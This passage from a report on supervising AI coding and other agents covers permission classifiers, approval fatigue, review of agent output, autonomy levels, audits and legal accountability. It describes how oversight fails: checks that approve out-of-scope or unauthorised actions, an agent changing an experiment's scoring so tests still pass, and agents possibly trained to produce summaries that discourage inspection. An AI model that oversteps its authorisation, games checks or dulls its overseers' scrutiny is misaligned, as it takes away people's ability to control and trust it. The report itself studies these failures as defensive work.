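In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the change's history.

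Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied this problem in three products. Their 128 maintenance tasks included deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The requests often left out an important limit. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files connected with certain tickets, when the agent should delete only those belonging to that user.

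The automated checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, both with the original request and with an added sentence stating the limits. The results for the original requests changed slightly because the checks don't always give the same decision for the same input.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
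|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |

These results are compatible with auto mode's 89% success rate in Anthropic's study because the two studies tested different abilities. Anthropic used commands that were clearly dangerous in themselves, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong file or job. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the high error rates mostly reflect missing information. The figures for Claude Code are imprecise because its agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions.

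When a request did not state its limits, neither stronger models nor more information about the files and jobs reliably improved the checks. The extra information became useful once the limits were stated. In a common test of several models, the average share of out-of-scope actions approved fell from 58% to 9% with the limits stated, and to 2% when the models could also read the results of earlier actions.

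Users have an important advantage here because they usually know whose files they meant. Anthropic's study could not measure this advantage, since recognising a clearly dangerous command doesn't require knowing what the user intended.

Stating the limits before the work starts may be even better. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits included, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This is probably a best case, because the added limits came from the benchmark's answers and were always complete. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong.

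A check can also correctly judge that an action is outside the limits and still approve it. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's check gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation and a medium rating for risk. It approved 16 of them anyway, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A company that wants binding limits has to state that low risk does not replace permission.

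### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

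This comparison is less informative than the experiment because it includes only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 20 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or less risky work. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish by how much.

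The 97% approval rate for permission prompts is also hard to interpret, because a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of the actions if nearly all of them were safe. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

One likely reason is that a plan describes the work in terms of the user's goals, while a command may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains. The 39% figure is not a rate of errors caught, since users can reject a plan simply to ask for a different approach. Plans may also need correction more often than individual commands do.

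Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and almost half of active users of its command-line version have written a standing permission for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. These figures don't measure the risk of automatic approval, because they exclude sessions in which nothing went wrong. They do suggest that, without an automated check, many users would realistically have no check at all.

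Experienced users use automatic approval more and also interrupt more often, which may partly reflect the product's settings. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. The Decoder emphasises that the increase in interruptions was small.

### Reviewing finished work

If people stop approving individual commands, they can still review the result. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of fatigue in 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

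Yu and colleagues interpret this mainly as reviewers taking less care. Approval rates for code written by people fell over a similar period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. The fall in comments is consistent with either explanation, because reviewers also write less when they find less to object to. Even the final approval rate was far below the 97% for permission prompts, so these reviewers were not approving everything by reflex.

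*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by controlling the quality of the code in a laboratory study. It gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A supervisor's sense of having been careful is therefore a poor measure of how well they reviewed the work.

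A clearer record of the agent's work might help, but it can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that searches the web. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only half of those participants noticed.

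The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable, but a reasonable approach can still include a mistaken step.

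Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that linked each item on the checklist to evidence in the full record. In the third study, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to be meaningful with so few people. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

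Professional developers do much of their oversight before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described setting limits and instructions, planning the work with the agent, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. When reviewing, they often assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan and that the code was correct if it passed the tests.

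These shortcuts make review manageable, but they are least useful against defects that pass the tests. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Most participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, and watching the agent may matter more when it works for hours.

Software could also search the record for decisions that deserve a person's attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task. In one example, an agent changes an experiment's scoring from requiring an exact match to accepting answers with similar meanings. The program still passes its tests, but the score no longer measures the same thing.

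Their method organises the record into a graph that connects each action with its source and its consequences. With it, most of the eight models got better at finding such decisions and the evidence for them. On records of real work, where the goal was to identify a decision before the user objected to it, the best score was 0.52 out of 1. The tests did not measure whether people made better decisions with the models' help. That needs a separate test, given the false confidence in the aquarium researchers' final study.

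### Whether automation pushes people out of review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make their supervisors worse at supervising. The agents produce more information than a person can follow, and people who no longer do the work lose the skills they need to judge it. This extends an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

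The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent to win approval, and tired users approve whatever looks convincing, training could favour smooth summaries that discourage close inspection. This risk is plausible, but the paper includes no measurements of it in deployed agents. Some of its evidence for declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI, so it is unclear how quickly experienced developers would lose their ability to review code.

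Supporters of automated checks can reply that people had largely stopped reviewing commands before auto mode replaced manual approval. A prompt approved by reflex adds little safety, and removing it leaves more time to review plans and important changes. Anthropic's study supports this reply for clearly dangerous commands. It does not show that users spend the saved time reviewing other work more carefully, and an automated check cannot take responsibility for what it allows.

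Mitchell and colleagues would change how people review agents' actions instead of accepting that they do it badly. They suggest grouping related actions into one review, asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and rotating people between tasks. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act. They agree that better tools would help but warn that explanations can encourage misplaced trust, as the new interface did in the aquarium researchers' study.

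None of the studies above tests whether these changes would make human review perform nearly as well as an automated check on routine commands. The poor results early in the testers' sessions suggest that breaks and rotation alone would not be enough. Grouping actions is more promising because it could make a review more like judging a plan, but it delays the first actions in each group.

They also propose that a company measure the problem by planting known errors among the actions it sends for review, much as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the maintenance company planted two a day, it would have 40 results after 20 working days, and checking them would take eight minutes of the supervisor's time per day. If the supervisor caught 32, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The company would have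 to make sure that a planted error could never take effect, even if the supervisor approved it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the review.

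## Changing an agent's autonomy on the evidence of its record

A company can use an agent's record of right and wrong actions to decide whether the agent needs more or less supervision. This is difficult because the supervisor sees only some of the actions and often corrects errors before anyone counts them.

### Competence-aware systems

Engineers can rarely tell before deployment how much autonomy an agent will handle well. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes agents designed to learn this from the help people give them. Whenever such an agent chooses an action, it also chooses how to involve a person.

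| Level | What the person does | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified autonomy | Decides whether the action may start | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and can take over | An override, or silence |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | None |

An autonomy profile lists the levels the agent may use for each action in each situation, so a robot might open one door unsupervised but need approval for another. A feedback profile estimates how the person is likely to respond. The agent then looks for the way to reach its goal that takes the least combined effort from itself and the person. The highest permitted level doesn't always take the least effort, because frequent overrides can take more of a person's time than approvals would.

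At first the agent knows little about how people will respond at levels it hasn't used, so it has to try them. Under Basich and colleagues' gated exploration rule, the agent is more likely to try a neighbouring level if it expects a low penalty for using it, but it needs a person's permission to use a level that its profile forbids. They recommend a restrictive starting profile where failure has serious consequences and a looser one elsewhere.

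They define the system's competence as the level that would be cheapest if the agent knew exactly how likely each response was. They prove that the agent will eventually reach this level in every situation, whatever it first assumed about the person, under three main conditions:

- The person responds consistently, and the probability of each response eventually stops changing.
- The agent keeps encountering every situation and trying every action in it.
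- The agent can get from its starting level to the best one through levels that the person is willing to permit.

Competence in this sense depends on both the agent and the person supervising it. If a supervisor wrongly believes that an agent can't edit a database safely, they will never let it do so, and the system will settle on a low level of autonomy however able the agent is. Trusting an agent too much is more dangerous. Users tend to approve more automatically as they gain experience, so an agent that learns from their approvals could infer that it needs less supervision when users are only checking less carefully.

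Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot delivering packages across a campus. When the robot repeated the same route, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first run. By the 150th run, it took 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. After about 275 responses, it had learned the best level of autonomy for nearly every situation it still encountered. The share of all possible situations for which it had learned the best level stayed near 90%, because it had stopped visiting the others. When the route changed each time, that share approached 100% after 450 runs and about 375 responses.

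In a second simulation, a car learned to drive around an obstacle in its lane and reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 responses. The best plan used only unsupervised actions, so the car then stopped receiving feedback. This is efficient as long as nothing changes, but if the car's abilities later declined, the model would have no new responses from which to learn that.

### Supervisors who change

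The original model assumes one person whose behaviour doesn't vary. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) adds who is available and in what condition, such as whether they are busy or have a poor connection. In the paper's example, a robot can reach a valuable destination across ice only with an expert's help, and an apprentice would probably steer it into the water. The available operator is an expert half the time. The original model treats the expert and the apprentice as one operator who succeeds about half the time, so it always sends the robot to a less valuable destination. The contextual model sends the robot across the ice when the expert is available.

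In a simulation of a drone taking photographs, the contextual model learned the best level in 100% of situations, compared with 78% for the original. Mahmud and colleagues also compared versions of the two models that were given the best levels from the start. The contextual model's reward from the photographs was lower (213 compared with 260), but its total reward was higher (188 compared with 116) because it used far less of the operators' time. The size of this advantage therefore depends on how heavily the total reward counts that time.

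The convergence result still holds, but it now requires the agent to encounter every situation with every kind of operator and to be able to observe the operator's condition. A maintenance agent could easily count how many reviews its supervisor has done today, but it would be much harder for it to tell how carefully the supervisor is reading.

### How long a record should be

Other proposals set a fixed standard for promotion. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) assesses each skill separately by the share of outputs that needed correction in successive fixed-size blocks, and requires a person to authorise the promotion.

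A short run of successes may be luck. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson bound, instead of the success rate. For a record of n successes and no errors, the bound is n/(n + 3.84), so ten successes support a competence of only 72%. If the maintenance team used this bound with its earlier thresholds, an agent with no errors would need 12 successes to reach the 75% threshold for making ordinary changes without asking, and 150 to reach the 97.5% threshold for changing the payments function.

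Regulators in Utah have applied a similar idea to medicine. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by a law firm, physicians check an AI system's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug. The system can then renew prescriptions by itself, and physicians review a random sample of about 10%. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months. A newer pilot lets another company's system issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

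A clean record of 250 renewals would support a competence of 98.5%, but it would provide little reassurance about rare harms. An error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in the first 250. The continuing random sample is therefore at least as important as the initial test.

### Gears and automatic fallback

A system can wait for a long record before giving an agent more autonomy, but it needs to restrict a failing robot arm immediately. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, July 2026) describes a controller with five execution "gears", including ones for observing, suggesting, planning and executing, which determine what an agent may do at a given moment. The controller releases an action only if its estimated utility is high enough, and certain events trigger a fallback automatically. Four governance states (stable, meta, assisted and regulated)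 sit above the gears, and the controller assigns them from evidence gathered while the system runs. This separates permission for the next action from the broader decision about how much autonomy an agent should have.

Ramaswamy and Wang prove several properties of the controller, including that robots under it will not collide if certain assumptions hold. They then simulate an assembly cell with three robot arms, with fault sizes based on measurements of how real arms lose positional accuracy. Over 10,000 episodes, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times faster.

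If each of the 10,000 episodes contained one anomaly, the margin of error on the 99.6% would be only about 0.1 percentage points. But even if no episode had a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.03% per episode, or about one in 3,300.

These figures apply only to the simulated cell. If a real arm can fail in a way the simulator leaves out, such as dropping a part because its gripper is worn, more simulated episodes would not reveal it. The detection rate also doesn't include false alarms, which matter because every unnecessary fallback slows the work. And since the baseline had a single agent, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the gears from that of several agents checking each other. The simulation is a good test of whether the controller handles the faults its designers expected, but a factory would still need trials on real arms to find the faults they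 missed.

### Masking

The maintenance company has a different problem, because the figures it sees every day don't measure how good its agents are. Three figures need to be kept separate with the good selection of 120 risky actions.

| Figure | Value | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw competence | 90% | The agents |
| Delivered quality | 94.8% | The agents, the selection and the supervisor |
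| Reviewed actions found wrong | 32% | The agents, the selection and the supervisor |

The supervisor finds 38.4 errors among 120 actions, or 32%. The team picked these actions because they looked risky, so 32% isn't the agents' overall error rate. If the selection improved until all 80 daily errors were among the 120, the supervisor would find 53% of the actions wrong, and a manager might restrict the agents even though they hadn't changed.

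Delivered quality misleads in the other direction, because correction keeps it high and hides a decline in the agents' raw competence. Azevedo calls this masking. Suppose raw competence falls from 90% to 87%, while the supervisor becomes more careful and catches all the errors in the reviewed work instead of 80% of them. Delivered quality stays at 94.8%, although the agents are making 30% more mistakes. Even if the supervisor doesn't change, raw competence can fall to 86.5% before delivered quality drops below the company's 93% target.

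*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with GPT-4, now a very old model. Asked to plan how to rearrange blocks, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 40 of 100 problems. After a separate program checked the plans and returned the invalid ones for revision, 88 were valid. The second figure is the right one for judging the whole system, but using it to decide whether GPT-4 still needed the checker would be a serious mistake, because the checker helped produce that result.

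In Azevedo's simulations, a system that granted authority based on the quality of corrected outputs gave its agents 36% too much. The exact figure depends on the simulation's assumptions. Whatever the size of the error, the remedy is to record each output before anyone corrects it and to keep the agent's success rate separate from the system's.

### A random audit

Someone has to check whether the original outputs were right, as well as record them. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample even when an agent has a low error rate. If the maintenance supervisor checks 20 randomly chosen actions a day, the team will have 500 results after 25 working days. With a raw competence of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points.

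That calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises every error. With a catch rate of 80%, the supervisor would find 8% of the audited actions wrong, and the team would divide by 0.8 to recover the true 10%. This raises the standard error to 1.5 points. If the team had estimated the catch rate from only 40 planted errors, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. The correction also assumes that the supervisor catches planted and ordinary errors at the same rate.

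The audit moves 20 of the supervisor's 120 daily reviews from risky actions to random ones. The supervisor would correct 6.4 of the roughly eight errors in 20 risky actions, but only 1.6 of the two errors in 20 random actions. The audit therefore lets through about five more errors a day, and delivered quality falls from 94.8% to 94.2%. This loss seems reasonable in return for knowing whether the agents are getting worse, particularly as quality stays above the target.

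The team can get a more precise estimate from the same 20 random reviews by combining them with the reviews of risky actions. Samani and Atkeson describe propensity weighting, which weights each result by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If the supervisor reviews the 100 riskiest actions and a random 20 of the other 700, each error in the risky group counts once and each error in the random group counts 35 times. The standard error, before correcting for missed errors, falls from 1.3 points to about 0.9.

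These figures are for the whole team, but autonomy decisions usually concern one agent and one kind of action. Split among eight agents, 500 audited actions come to about 62 each, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points per agent. Results could be pooled across agents that use the same model for the same work, but this might hide the fact that one of them had bad instructions.

The audit is also slow. Azevedo estimates how long a system can run before someone has to intervene by dividing its margin above the quality target by the rate at which quality is falling. Leaving aside his allowance for complicated workflows, a team that delivers 94.2%, aims for 93% and loses 0.1 points a day has 12 days, less than half the 25 days the audit takes. Azevedo's simulations confirmed that the time halves when quality falls twice as fast, but the formula overestimated the time by about 20%, so 10 days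 would be a safer figure. The team therefore needs some rules for lowering autonomy that don't wait for the audit.

### When to lower autonomy

A new model version is the clearest case of a record going out of date, because the old record describes a different agent. Even a better model may be worse at some tasks or ask for help at different times. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents lose autonomy automatically if an upgrade pushes their error measures past a limit, and *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) would keep the restriction in place until the agent has passed its tests again. The team can speed up retesting by running the new version on past tasks with known outcomes.

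Some agents change without a new version number. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own prompts, skills and memory as they work. A rule tied to model upgrades would miss these changes, so the company should record them too. The convergence result for competence-aware systems can't be relied on for these agents, because it assumes that an agent's abilities eventually stop changing.

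A record also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution*, an agent that has earned trust in coding starts again at a neutral 50% when it first does medical work. This is stricter than necessary when the two kinds of work are similar, but an average across both could hide poor results on the new one. A record is harder to interpret when several things change at once. Samani and Atkeson mention a team of agents that moved to a new 3D printer and received different documentation at the same time, which made it hard to tell what had affected the results.

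Evidence can become stale even without a known change, because the code and the company's customers shift gradually. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* lets an agent's trust score decay towards 50% with a half-life of 30 days. Without a checked action, a score of 90% would fall below the 75% threshold after about 20 days and reach 70% after 30.

In Azevedo's model, old evidence expires as new evidence arrives, so the estimate settles between the agent's true competence and a starting value. If evidence arrives five times as fast as it expires and the starting value is 50%, the estimate for an agent that is right 90% of the time settles at 83%. Even a perfect agent's estimate would settle at 92%, so it could never meet the 97.5% threshold for the payments function. Expiry makes a system more cautious, but if evidence expires too fast, no record can justify autonomy on important work.

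Many of these rules cut autonomy quickly and restore it slowly. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that assigns an agent one of six levels of authority, based on a score that combines trust, stability and risk. An agent rose one level after three good readings in a row, and lost authority as soon as its score fell by more than 0.10 in one step. When performance dropped suddenly, the rule responded immediately, two steps sooner than a rule that needed three readings to lower authority as well as to raise it.

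When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 10 or 20 steps, the fast rule never responded. Agents had more authority than their scores supported for 16 to 18 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 under the slower rule. The obvious solution is to restrict an agent if its score drops sharply or falls below a fixed level, though Shihab and colleagues haven't tested this combination. The simulation used invented scores and no real agents, but the fast rule's weakness against gradual declines follows from the rule's design.

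A single severe error may justify a restriction even if it hardly changes the success rate. Suppose one of the 500 audited actions deleted a database that takes 1,000 minutes to rebuild. The deletion lowers the measured success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but it adds an average of 2 minutes of repair time per action, more than the 1.6 minutes that all the ordinary errors add. Because this estimate rests on one event, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a few seconds to 11 minutes. But requiring approval for deletions while someone investigates takes very little of the supervisor's time, so the team can do it without waiting for a better estimate.

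### Records on reversible and irreversible actions

Irreversible actions are so rare that an agent can build an excellent record while taking hardly any. If they make up 0.8% of the maintenance team's actions, as Anthropic estimated for tool calls, the 500 audited actions would include about four. Even if the agents got all four right, their true error rate on irreversible actions could be as high as 50%.

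An agent's success on reversible actions is poor evidence that it will succeed on irreversible ones. When an action is reversible, the agent can try a change, see a test fail, undo it and try again. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right, an agent with two attempts gets the right result 91% of the time. An irreversible action allows only one attempt, so the agent's chance of success is 70%, not the 91% in its record. The two kinds of action can also require different knowledge. An agent that writes good code may still delete a database without checking for a backup.

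Collecting a record that justifies autonomy could take months. If an error takes 1,000 minutes to repair and a review takes 4, the threshold is a 99.6% success rate. To meet it under the Wilson bound, the team would need 957 irreversible actions without an error. At about six a day, that would take some 150 working days, or seven months, and the company would probably have changed the model by then.

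Continuing to review every irreversible action is much easier. Six reviews a day take about 26 minutes, which leaves the supervisor time to review more than 110 other actions. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* similarly reserves full autonomy for tasks where a mistake can do only limited damage. Since agents may not recognise which actions are irreversible, the team should also check a random sample of their classifications.

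## Responsibility, law and the cost of selective oversight

The maintenance supervisor reviews 120 actions a day and does not review the other 680. If one of those 680 deletes a customer's invoices, nobody chose that deletion, but someone did choose how many supervisors to hire, which actions to escalate and what the agents may delete. Those decisions largely determine who benefits from selective oversight and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

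### Speed, thresholds and who pays for errors

Reviewing all 800 actions would take 3,200 minutes a day, the work of nearly seven supervisors. If they kept the 80% catch rate, 16 errors a day would remain, compared with 41.6 if one supervisor reviewed a good selection. The extra reviews would take 2,720 minutes and prevent 25.6 errors, about 106 minutes per error. The company needs only 16 minutes to repair an error, so it saves time by reviewing less. But if each error also takes up more than 90 minutes of customers' time, customers lose more time than the company saves.

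The strongest argument for speed is that customers benefit from it too, since a security fix that waits days for a reviewer leaves them exposed. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work by themselves. The strongest argument for review is that customers didn't agree to the risk and can't see which actions nobody checked.

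The choice of escalation threshold raises the same conflict. A company that counts only its own 16-minute repairs will set the threshold at 75%. If customers lose another 64 minutes per error, the total loss is 80 minutes and the threshold should be 95%. The agent that has read ten clean files is 84.2% likely to be right. If it acts without asking, the company saves about a minute and a half on average, but customers lose ten minutes.

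There are still good reasons to let the company set the threshold. It knows how often its agents are right and what a review costs, and it can adjust quickly. Customers who pay nothing for reviews might err the other way and ask for a review of everything. Making the company compensate customers would solve much of the problem, because the company would then arrive at 95% by its own calculation. This works only if the people harmed can discover the error and trace it to the company. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the people harmed may not even be customers. A booking agent can cancel the travel of a passenger who never used it.

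### Central checks and detailed records

A company can send every agent's actions through one central check or give each agent its own. With a central check, staff have only one set of rules to update. A central check can also detect when two harmless-looking changes conflict, as in the billing example. Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures caused less extra work in centralised teams than in independent ones.

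The disadvantage is that all eight agents then share the check's blind spots and outages. The team takes an action every 36 seconds on average, so if the check fails for ten minutes, the company must either stop eight agents or let about 17 actions through unchecked. Stopping delays the company's work, while continuing puts the risk on its customers. A sensible compromise is to allow only reversible actions until the check is working again. A second check built on a different model would help with blind spots, but the company would have to pay for both.

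Detailed records mainly benefit people who were harmed and anyone investigating what happened. They disadvantage others, including people whose private data they contain and the supervisor, whose every decision becomes visible to an employer. Shi and DiFranzo note that a full record may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same action, linked by a shared identifier.

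Storing everything also doesn't mean anyone will read it. In six months, the maintenance team would produce about 100,000 action records, and at four minutes each, one person would need more than three years to examine them. Records are most useful when someone already has a complaint about a particular action. The company could keep the permission, command and result for every action, and delete copies of customers' files much sooner. But nobody knows in advance which details an investigation will need, so it seems reasonable to keep fuller records of irreversible actions.

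### An impossibility theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some outcomes, there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility among the people and agents involved. They start from four premises:

1. Someone can be responsible for an outcome only if their actions affected it.
2. Nobody's share of the responsibility can exceed the probability they could have given that kind of outcome, considering what they did and knew.
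3. At least one participant has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent, such as when an agent proposes a change, a supervisor corrects it and the agent revises it. Each AI agent's autonomy score is the share of its behaviour that the supervisor would not approve, multiplied by the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor lacks. Λ is the lowest autonomy score of any AI agent in the loop.

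Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that nobody in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second premise, nobody's share can exceed this figure either. With n participants in the loop, the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is below 100% whenever:

Λ > 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 50% for a loop of one supervisor and one agent, and 66.7% for a loop of three. In an example with three financial trading agents, Λ is 62.1%, so each participant can take up to 37.9% of the responsibility and the total can reach 100%. If Λ rises to 70%, each can take only 30%, and 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

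Better records don't help under these premises unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy, for instance by letting people understand more of what the agents know. One-way review avoids the problem, because the theorem applies only where there is a feedback loop. But in the maintenance team, that would prevent an agent from revising its work after a correction. The paper also tests the formula on 3,000 randomly generated teams, which confirms that the calculations are consistent but not that the model fits real organisations.

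### Premises that organisations may reject

The second premise is the easiest to reject. Suppose a driver runs a red light, with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits someone. The premise would limit the driver's responsibility to 1%, but most people and most courts would hold the driver fully responsible for taking the risk.

The second and fourth premises can conflict even when no AI is involved. If an engineer working alone runs a command with a 10% chance of destroying the invoices, and it destroys them, the engineer can take only 10% of the responsibility, and nobody else can take the rest. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 100%. Without this assumption, an acceptable division may not exist even below the threshold.

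The limit on foresight is also doubtful. A supervisor who can't follow an agent's reasoning may still know from a random audit that it is right 90% of the time. The proof limits how much information people have about an outcome, which is different from how probable they can judge it to be. An outcome that nearly always happens is easy to predict without special information.

Organisations can reject the fourth premise too, because they don't have to divide responsibility into individual shares. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Employers are commonly liable for their employees' mistakes at work, including mistakes the employer didn't foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible collectively. Their own framework creates another difficulty by allowing software to hold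 a share of responsibility. In their hospital example, the physician in the loop can take at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so at least 17.5% would fall on AI systems that can't compensate a patient.

The theorem is still a useful warning against holding one supervisor responsible for everything a team does, because a person with time for 120 reviews cannot fairly be blamed for 680 actions they never saw.

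### Responsibility through authority, records and repair

Shi and DiFranzo treat accountability as a procedure instead of a division of blame. Someone must be able to question an action, judge it and require a correction. They follow a single action through seven stages, which can be applied to the deleted invoices:

| Stage | Question about the deletion |
|---|---|
| Permission | Who allowed the agent to delete these files? |
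| Action | Which command deleted them? |
| Trace | Is there enough evidence to reconstruct what happened? |
| Checkpoint | Could anyone have stopped the command before it ran? |
| Validation | Did someone or something independent of the agent check the result? |
| Recovery | Can the company restore the invoices? |
| Contestation | Can the customer complain and get a review? |

The customer needs the invoices back and can get them without anyone calculating percentages of responsibility. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a good record doesn't make the deletion any more foreseeable.

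Public documents suggest that the later stages receive much less attention. Of the 63 research papers and other sources about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly described how agents use tools and 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only six clearly described where checkpoints were, four described independent validation, two described recovery and one described contestation. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose detailed sources, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls that they don't describe publicly.

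Irreversible actions cannot be repaired, and a detailed record can leave users to find and prove errors after it is too late to prevent them. The permission and checkpoint stages are therefore very important. If nobody reviewed an action, the company that deployed the agents should be responsible to the customer, because it chose their permissions and the amount of review. The supervisor should be responsible for decisions they had the time and information to make, and the supplier of the agents should be responsible for defects it could have prevented or failed to disclose.

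### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "providers", which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them. Its oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses such as access to education. A team of agents that does ordinary software maintenance would usually fall outside these categories, but one that ranks university applicants would probably be covered.

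The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The table lists what the overseer must be able to do and what this would plausibly require when most actions go unreviewed.

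| The overseer must be able to | Likely requirement under selective review |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for each kind of work, and some monitoring of unreviewed actions |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Training, and tests of how many errors the overseer catches |
| Interpret its output correctly | Access to the evidence behind an action |
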